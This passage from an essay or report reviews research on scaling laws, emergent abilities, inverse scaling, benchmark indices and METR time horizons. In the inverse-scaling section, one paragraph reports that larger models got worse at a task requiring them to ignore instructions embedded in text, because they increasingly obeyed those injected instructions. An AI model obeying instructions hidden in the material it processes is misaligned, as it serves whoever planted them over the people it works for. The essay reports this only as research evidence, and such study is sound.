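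Meta made two choices that probably helped. It measured loss on the correct answers to the test questions, which are much more closely related to the test than general text. It also fitted the score curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small runs, so it had some evidence about the upper part of the curve before it trained the new model.

Forecasts from compute alone may not reach so far. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) withheld the largest Pythia model's score on school mathematics problems and tried to predict it from models trained with less compute. The predictions became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. They then replaced compute with the probability that each model assigned to a written-out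 correct solution. The constants of that curve barely changed even when the fit used only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the final predictions were about as accurate as before.

### How many tests follow a clean trend

Gadre's group averaged over 17 of 46 tests, including only tests on which some model with 154 million parameters beat guessing by at least 10 percentage points. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46. Scores on only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly enough to lie near a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed sharply.

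The figure of 39 percent probably understates how often loss and score are related. A score that stays flat and then climbs counts as irregular by this standard, but an S-shaped relationship would produce the same pattern. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, so some of the tests without a trend may have been too hard for every model in the study. Even so, a developer who picked one of these tests at random and drew a straight line through the results of small models would be misled more often than not.

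The details of the test matter too. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, scores rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean trend in another group's. The two groups used different network designs and question formats, and Gadre's version had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, the other group's models showed no trend, but only because their losses were too close together for one to be visible. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better measurement methods might overcome many of these difficulties.

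### Scores that depend on the wrong answers

Part of the difficulty in predicting capability from loss comes from how researchers score multiple-choice tests. They compare the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options and count the most probable one as its answer. The score therefore depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. A larger model can give the right option a higher probability than a smaller model does and still get the question wrong, if it gives a wrong option an even higher probability.

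| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the first wrong option | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the second wrong option | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the third wrong option | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Loss on the right option | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model has learned to rule out two wrong answers, which is progress, but it has become more likely to choose the third.

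Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters in five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' results and their training compute, where 1 is perfect. On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90 percent of the questions. That fell to about 40 percent of the questions when they used the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

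Schaeffer and colleagues explain why these fluctuations need not cancel over a long test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, and nothing guarantees an opposite change on another question. Forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well might help, but it would be hard, because questions on which the right answer had the same probability could differ by many orders of magnitude in the probability of the wrong ones.

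A flat multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a larger network has stopped learning, because the network could be assigning more and more probability to the right answers without yet ranking them first.

Total scores can still be fairly regular over a short range. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the claim that such forecasts are unreliable, and blame the two-step method for adding the errors of one fit to those of the other. At Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a formula that goes straight from compute to score:

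−log(score) = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α differ for each test. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero. On twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the formula's predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at worst.

These are good results, but the models it forecast used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest ones in the fit. The increase from one GPT generation to the next was about ten times as large. The fit also excluded any result less than 5 points above random guessing, so it covered only test scores that had already started to rise.

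### One curve for each task

Loss and ability can be related without the relation being smooth or easy to extrapolate. For example, Lourie and colleagues found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their loss is equal. They trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters on one collection of educational web pages and gave them six multiple-choice tests. On each test the results lay along a single curve, but it was noisy and sometimes went down as well as up.

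A large network trained on little text could have learned quite different things from a small network trained on a lot, even if the two predicted text equally well on average. An earlier study by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data stay on the same curve even when they use different tokenizers. Gadre's group saw the same tendency in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

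The new evidence is weaker than it appears, because networks this small barely do better than guessing on tests such as MMLU, and two models that are both guessing will have similar scores whatever their loss. The relationship between loss and score might also be different for essays, proofs or long programming tasks than for multiple-choice questions.

If the finding holds more widely, it is useful even to a developer who cannot forecast any particular ability. If one network design needs half as much compute as another to reach any given loss, it should also need half as much to reach any ability on the curve, whatever those abilities turn out to be. Lourie and colleagues used this reasoning to compare two positions for the normalization layers, which keep a network's internal values within a workable range. In their small experiments, the position that is now standard did better, a choice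 that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Small experiments also need far less compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

### Why different training data give a different curve

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and the training data determine which kinds a model predicts well. Suppose the text used to measure loss is 95 percent general prose and 5 percent mathematics. One model has a loss of 2.00 on both. Another has trained on much more mathematics, and its loss is 2.05 on the prose and 1.00 on the mathematics. Both have an average loss of about 2.00, but the second is far better at predicting mathematics and will probably solve more problems. If a developer keeps the mix of training data fixed, models tend to improve on all kinds of text together, so the average is a better guide to how well they predict each kind.

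Near the end of training, Meta gave a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters a small number of practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks. Its results on held-out problems improved by 24 percent on the easier benchmark and 6.4 percent on the harder one. So little extra text probably didn't change the model's loss on ordinary prose by much. The same problems made almost no difference to the model with 405 billion parameters, which suggests that a large enough network may learn the skill without special practice.

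The choice of text for measuring loss can also change which models seem to gain ability sooner. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on C4 text, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to gain ability sooner as their loss fell, but when they measured the same models' loss on computer code, those trained on C4 did. The test scores were the same in both comparisons.

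Loss is least informative when models have little in common. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to predict how 18 reasoning models from six families would rank on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave an agreement of only 0.36 with their ranking on the tests, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models had also gone through different kinds of later training, so their loss on web text was unlikely to be a good guide to their reasoning.

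Patel and colleagues did much better with worked solutions. They gave each model a solution written by a stronger model and recorded, at each token, how uncertain the model being tested was and how highly it ranked the actual next token. A combination of these measurements, fitted on other tests, reached an agreement of 0.81. When limited to one measurement, they most often chose how frequently the model's top guess matched the solution, with extra weight on rare tokens. This fits the idea that a few decisive tokens matter more than the average, though a version of loss that gave different weights to the solution's tokens did no better than loss on web text.

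### Whether abilities follow a law

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued on their blog AI Snake Oil in 2024 that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, which hardly matters to users. Users care about new abilities, whose emergence, they wrote, "is not governed by any law-like behavior." Larger models had gained new abilities so far, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no regularity that would justify expecting this to continue. If models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training text, progress could stop once more text adds no new tasks, and the trend in loss would not predict this. They acknowledged in a footnote that new abilities would be predictable if someone found a measure that changed smoothly, but thought such measures were hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

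This is partly overstated, because a single curve relating loss to performance on each task is a regularity, even if nobody knows its shape in advance. Researchers have also found measures that improve smoothly for some tasks, such as the average logarithm of the success rate, which OpenAI used for programming problems.

But the successful forecasts all relied on existing models that already showed some of the ability being predicted. OpenAI set aside the problems that its small models almost never solved, Gadre's group averaged over tests on which a small model already beat guessing, and Krajewski's group left out scores close to chance. Meta had its older and larger models to help with the upper part of the curve. None of these methods would have worked for an ability that no existing model had begun to show. Narayanan and Kapoor were concerned with those abilities, and they still seem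 to be right about them, whether such abilities appear suddenly at some threshold of loss or build up gradually in a way no test can detect.

The evidence shows that among base models trained on the same data, the one with the lower loss is usually more capable, so a developer can rely on loss when choosing between designs. However, loss does not predict which abilities the model will have.

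## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

On some tests, scores stay at the level of guessing across several model sizes, then rise steeply in larger models. Abilities that appear this way are called emergent. Researchers disagree about whether the models themselves change abruptly or the scoring makes a gradual change look abrupt, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still describes the suddenness as contested. This matters because if abilities come in jumps, a developer who gains nothing from one increase in size can't conclude that the next will also fail to help.

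### Abilities that smaller models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues, gives the usual definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Most of the survey's cases use few-shot prompts, which show the model a few solved examples before the question.

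| Test | Models at or near chance | Models clearly above chance | Training compute of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | Smaller versions of GPT-3 | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters | 2 × 10^22 |
| MMLU exam questions | About 10 billion parameters or fewer | 70 to 280 billion parameters | 3 to 5 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | GPT-3 with 175 billion, Chinchilla with 70 billion | PaLM with 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

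When GPT-3 failed at the Word in Context benchmark, OpenAI's researchers suspected the problem was that it read text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that read in both. Google's PaLM also read in only one direction, but it succeeded once it was large enough.

Factors other than size also mattered. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, were near chance on 14 tasks from the BIG-bench collection. A PaLM model with only 62 billion did better, perhaps because of better training data. Wei and colleagues therefore don't claim that an ability requires any particular size.

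The jumps may also be less abrupt than they look, because each model family contained only a few sizes. PaLM, for example, had no model between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. A score that rose steadily between those sizes would produce the same two points on the chart as one that jumped suddenly.

### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) is the best-known critique. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. In the table, accuracy per token rises by 15 percentage points from each row to the next.

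| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely right | Gain since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% | |
| 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% | 1.2 points |
| 80% | 2.0 | 10.7% | 9.4 points |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% | 49.1 points |

As accuracy per token rises from 80 to 95 percent, the share of correct answers rises from about 11 to 60 percent. Yet the average number of wrong tokens falls by 1.5 from each row to the next. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would probably get nothing right and the model in the second only one or two, so both would look incapable. The same compounding lets small gains in accuracy greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

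Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only perfect answers, performance on the longer answers seemed to jump. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the small models gave some perfect answers, more often than expected by chance.

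They then looked at other researchers' published results on BIG-bench. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities Wei had listed there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other marks multiple-choice answers right or wrong. If most tasks in the collection use these two rules, the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. They ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

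In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, a field where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct pictures. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Networks that recognise handwritten characters showed the same pattern when an answer counted as correct only if every character in a group was right.

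These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create an apparent jump, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have some emergent abilities. They also suspect that some of the reports were due to chance. BIG-bench had about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations in which a steep curve could appear by chance.

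### One calculation and two verdicts

Wei and colleagues had already made part of this argument. They warned that exact matching can hide gradual gains, and on six BIG-bench tasks they found that small models were assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this explained the jumps only partly at best, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a rising probability doesn't change the score until the right option becomes more probable than the others.

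The two camps accept the same arithmetic but disagree about which column of the table measures ability. Critics of emergence choose the number of wrong tokens, which falls steadily, and consider the jump in correct answers an artefact. Their opponents reply that many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A bank, for example, can't use a sum with one wrong digit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, argue that the measure people care about may itself be discontinuous. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise treats the dispute as being about both what counts as mastering a task and the mathematical form of the score.

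The better column to use depends on the task. A translation with two clumsy words out of ten keeps much of its value, so exact matching would exaggerate the jump in usefulness. One wrong token can ruin a sum or a computer program, so counting wrong tokens would hide the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure depends on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether human judgement has such thresholds.

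Their argument is stronger on whether jumps can be predicted than on whether usefulness jumps. A developer who tracked accuracy per token through the first three rows could predict the jump in the fourth, even if the model really does become much more useful to customers at that point.

### Thresholds that remain under smoother scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some jumps remain under a continuous measure, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and a set of school mathematics problems in both languages), all three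 models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then their scores climbed.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous measures. The probability of the right answer also stayed flat until the threshold and then rose. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but this improvement did not reflect knowledge. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and gives a random option a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns only to spread its probability evenly, its score improves to 0.75, but it still knows nothing. The models' scores were no better than 0.75 before the threshold. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer's group saw in LaMDA might have had the same cause, though Du's experiments do not establish that.

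Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. By this definition, a smaller network trained on more text can cross the same threshold as a larger one, so the ability isn't exclusive to large networks. The score curve bent at a loss of 2.2, but scores rose gradually below that point rather than jumping.

It is unclear why the four tests share one threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that these tests are harder. The need to learn the multiple-choice format does not fully explain the threshold, because the mathematics problems have no answer options and a reading test with a format much like MMLU's improved from the start. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and tokenizer.

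Another reply is that small networks cannot do some tasks at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a Transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. A network with too few layers would lack the ability under any scoring rule. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that coincided across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Both results concern small or artificial cases, and it is unknown how much of what large models do depends on such thresholds.

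### The luck of the training run

Developers usually train one model of each size. A random seed sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training text, so a different seed would give a slightly different model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what a scaling chart would look like if researchers trained hundreds of models at every size.

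In one study, researchers trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that works for longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As model size increased, the share of successful models and their average accuracy both rose gradually. But a chart with only one model per size could show either a steady climb or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

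Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's chance of learning the method is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might see the first two fail and the rest succeed, and conclude that the ability emerges at the third size. Another might see the third fail as well and conclude that it emerges at the fourth. Neither would have found a real threshold, because the chance of learning rises steadily with size.

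Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold, at a smaller size than the jump on a typical chart. Single-layer networks never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Once networks had enough layers, some runs abruptly began to succeed, though most still failed at that size. The skill seems to require a minimum capacity, with a long range of sizes above it where learning the skill is partly luck.

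The two groups remained under continuous scoring, which counts against the view that all jumps are artefacts. Zhao's group also saw them in a language model. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, then retrained it on news mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 10 percent MMLU in the mixture, some models produced almost no valid answers, while others answered in the right format and scored at or above chance. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level with every seed. The training loss varied smoothly across seeds, without splitting into two groups. A developer can therefore forecast a model's loss correctly and still not know which of two such groups it will fall into.

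These networks are tiny by current standards, and resetting two layers only approximates training a model from scratch. Repeating the experiment with a network as large as a leading model would cost far too much, so nobody knows how much luck matters at that size.

### Seeing a threshold before reaching it

Most methods of forecasting test scores fail when every existing model still scores at chance. Snell and colleagues found a partial way around this. Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on examples of one task, makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model. Using more examples raises this loss threshold further. The team fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, measured how the threshold moved, and extrapolated to models given only a few examples in their prompts.

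Researchers used checkpoints from several points in the training of a public 3-billion-parameter model to predict thresholds that they could check in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. The method could make predictions for models trained with about four times as much compute on MMLU and school mathematics problems, but only about twice as much on tests of everyday knowledge and grammar.

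OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding reached much further, a thousand times ahead, but it was for an ability that smaller models already showed. The margin of 0.1 is also wide. Snell and colleagues tried their method on a difficult programming test that every Llama 2 model failed, and estimated that the ability would appear once the loss fell 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. By their conversion, this would take about 325 billion parameters, plausibly 250 to 500 billion, but nobody has trained the model that would test this prediction.

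Still, the result weakens the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle. If a smaller model gains an ability after a little extra training, it may already have had most of what the ability requires. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an existing ability or speeds up the formation of a new one.

### What a jump implies about returns to size

Even a real jump does not show that returns to size are increasing overall. The gains shrink near the top, as on any S-shaped score curve. In the table of ten-token answers, successive steps added about 1, 9 and 49 points, but the next can add at most 40. A larger network's total gain depends on how many thresholds it crosses and how valuable the abilities beyond them are.

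Nobody has counted the thresholds at which new abilities appear. The survey by Wei and colleagues can't serve as a count because they selected tasks on which scores had risen steeply. Scores on many other tasks improved smoothly, and on dozens of BIG-bench tasks even the largest models of 2022 still scored no better than chance.

Whether returns diminish depends on the spacing of the loss thresholds at which new abilities appear, as well as their number. Suppose abilities appeared at equal intervals of 0.03 in loss below Chinchilla's. On the corrected DeepMind curve, reaching the first would take about 3 times Chinchilla's compute, the second about 5 times the compute of the first, and the third about 8 times the compute of the second. Returns would diminish even though each ability appeared suddenly. If the thresholds got closer together near the irreducible loss, returns could hold steady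 or grow. The evidence for sudden abilities doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Even if every sudden jump in ability were a measurement artefact, that would not imply diminishing returns, because small gains in accuracy per token could still compound into large gains on whole tasks.

Thresholds make a flat score weaker evidence that increasing model size has stopped helping. For example, in 2020, Word in Context looked like a task that enlarging GPT-3 could not solve. But the same reasoning lets an optimist explain away any failure by saying that the threshold is at a slightly larger scale. Wei and colleagues accept that some abilities may never appear, or may appear and then level off far below what people need, and Du and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees new thresholds at larger scales.

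### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On a few tasks, larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, with a top prize of $100,000. The organizers awarded third prizes to 11 of the 99 entries but judged none good enough for a first or second prize. People find the winning tasks easy.

In one of them, Memo Trap, the model must write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models are more likely to write "fonder", because they have memorised the saying better. Another task adds "not" to ordinary questions, such as whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models answer at random, while larger ones associate beagles with dogs but fail to account for the "not", so they choose the wrong answer. In other winning tasks, models imitated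 a common human error or inferred the wrong pattern from the examples in the prompt.

In many of these cases, the models gave worse answers because they had become better at predicting ordinary text. Their loss fell as usual, so these cases are direct evidence that lower loss does not always bring greater capability.

Most of the downward trends did not last when Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the 11 tasks with PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. They suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. Small models would be unable to do either task, medium-sized models would do the easier one, and large models would learn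 to ignore it and do the intended one. Adding one solved example to the prompt ended the steady decline on the remaining four tasks.

Even when PaLM's performance recovered with size, its largest version was often no better than its smallest. GPT-4 later scored almost perfectly on a test of logical deduction on which most earlier large models had scored near zero, but on Memo Trap it was still below chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

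Performance can also improve and then worsen as training compute increases. In one contest task, models had to repeat or capitalise the text that followed and ignore any instructions in it. Models improved at this up to about 10^21 operations of training compute. Beyond that they got worse, because they had become better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore.

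*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger models still did worse than smaller ones. These made up 3.9 to 11.3 percent of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On them, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68 percent, while those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41 to 54 percent. Selecting problems on which larger models did worse would turn up some by chance, but the pattern held in four separate model families, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

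## What does it show that benchmark scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute?

Performance on a single task can jump, stall or fall as models grow. Scores on whole benchmarks are steadier because they average over many questions. In the middle of their range, they rise by about the same number of points each time training compute grows tenfold, which makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. Each extra point then requires the same percentage increase in compute, so it takes more additional compute than the point before. The line doesn't show whether each tenfold increase adds less ability than the last, because a point near the top of a test may represent more or less ability than a point in the middle.

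### Equal gains for ten times the compute

The formula for such a line is

score = a + b × log10(C)

where C is training compute and b is the number of points that a tenfold increase adds. The gain from one more unit of compute is proportional to b/C, so it falls to a tenth when C is ten times larger. If b is 20 points, going from 10^23 to 10^24 operations adds 20 points for 9 × 10^23 extra operations, and the next 20 points take 9 × 10^24.

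Ord's essay for Forethought uses a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and also with the logarithm of the compute used to answer. Ord points out that needing exponentially more resources for linear gains is typical of brute-force methods, which try every possible solution in turn. By this standard, benchmark scores look even worse than loss, because a power law requires less than exponential growth in compute, even when its exponent is tiny.

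A percentage score can't follow a straight line for long, because it can't exceed 100 percent, and the line is usually the middle of an S-curve. On the standard S-curve, the logistic, a small increase in the logarithm of compute raises the score by an amount proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the current score as a fraction. This gain is 84 percent of its maximum when the score is 30 or 70 percent, and 36 percent of its maximum when the score is 10 or 90 percent. Someone who sees only scores between 30 and 70 percent could therefore mistake the curve for a line.

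David Owen fitted S-curves of this kind in 2024 to public models from many developers, using compute as the predictor even though some developers get much better performance from the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto allowed for that difference in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, then looked for the weighted averages of those scores that best captured how the models differed. One average accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three accounted for about 97 percent.

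Within each family, the main average rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. Ruan and colleagues then predicted scores on more complicated tasks by fitting an S-curve to these averages. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent.

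Their result makes it unlikely that the straight line is a peculiarity of one test or company. However, the main average is of percentage scores, so it has to flatten once models have nearly solved the tests, whatever happens to their ability. Checking whether the line continues requires a measure without a maximum score.

### One index from many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a measure at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with colleagues from Google DeepMind. Epoch publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The formula behind it gives each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d:

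score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

The constant a determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If a is 1, a model 2 units above that difficulty scores 88 percent and a model 1 unit below it scores 27 percent.

A program searches for the values of a, c and d that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared on this scale, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The index continues when a new benchmark replaces one that has become too easy.

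The capability scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them while halving every a. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an a of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, but this does not mean that GPT-5 is two-thirds more capable. In the units that Epoch now uses, GPT-5 scores 150.

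The fitting program isn't given any information about compute, yet the index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. To measure the slope, Ho's group needed models that differed in compute but not in training method, and found enough of them in three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168 per unit of natural logarithm, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the index. At that rate, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by increasing compute alone would take about 520 times as much compute.

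That figure is very uncertain. The slopes for the three generations ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so the required increase could be anywhere from 190-fold to 6,300-fold. Four models per generation are also too few to rule out a slight curve.

### The same models measured in hours

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits an S-curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

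GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes several times faster. Its success rate also varied between tasks of similar length, rather than being about 50% on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

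Horizons have grown exponentially over time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158. It took the following estimates from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon (95 percent interval) | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
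| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The horizon and the index are closely related. Ho's group fitted a formula to about 60 percent of the models for which they had both, and checked it on the rest:

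horizon in minutes = e^(3.69c − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85. Under the formula, the horizon grows exponentially as the index rises steadily. Combining the formula with the slope for compute gives a horizon proportional to C^0.62, since 3.69 × 0.168 is 0.62. The table applies both fits to a series of hypothetical models that start at GPT-4's index and use the same training methods. The scores are for an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.18 and a = 2.5.

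| Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Index | Benchmark score | Time horizon | Horizon gained since the last row | Gain per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 19% | 3.8 minutes | | |
| 10 | 1.99 | 38% | 16 minutes | 12 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 100 | 2.37 | 62% | 65 minutes | 50 minutes | 0.55 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.76 | 81% | 272 minutes | 207 minutes | 0.23 minutes |

Each tenfold increase in compute raises the index and the benchmark score by a roughly constant amount, while the gain in the horizon quadruples each time. But each added unit of compute brings a smaller gain than the last on all three scales. Gains in the horizon would grow with each added unit only if its exponent were above 1.

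The exponent of 0.62 is a rough estimate at best, since the lowest and highest Llama slopes would give 0.44 and 0.74. The horizon formula also compares models from different years, which differed in training methods as well as compute. If newer methods such as reinforcement learning improved performance on long tasks more than other abilities, extra compute alone would lengthen the horizon less than the formula implies. A reliable exponent would require measuring horizons for models of several sizes trained in the same way.

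### Scales without equal steps

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that charts of the index and of time horizons are essentially the same chart with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis has equal steps. On a scale with equal steps, such as Celsius, each degree is the same amount of extra heat. Test scores rank people or models roughly correctly, but a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics isn't 50 percent better at it than one who scores 4.

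In Epoch's index, the assumed S-curve determines the size of the steps. On every benchmark, a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts the same as a rise from 73 to 88 percent. A different curve might fit the scores about as well, and it would stretch some parts of the index and compress others. This probably wouldn't change the overall pattern, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order. But that correlation is also a reason for caution, because a chart of ranks would look nearly as straight, and a company could make it steeper just by releasing more models.

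Test designers also change the tests as models improve, so that they can still distinguish between current models. Ho's group found that the leading models' index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR's horizons began growing faster at around the same time. According to the essay, both accelerations could reflect a change in the tests. The method Ho's group used to detect acceleration also reported one 38 percent of the time on artificial data that had none.

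Hours have a true zero and a fixed unit, but equal numbers of hours need not represent equal amounts of ability. If they did, the three months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would have brought more progress than all the previous history of AI, because the time horizon started at 4.9 hours and rose by 7.1. Hardly anyone would accept that. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon rose by only 21 minutes, from 49 to 70.

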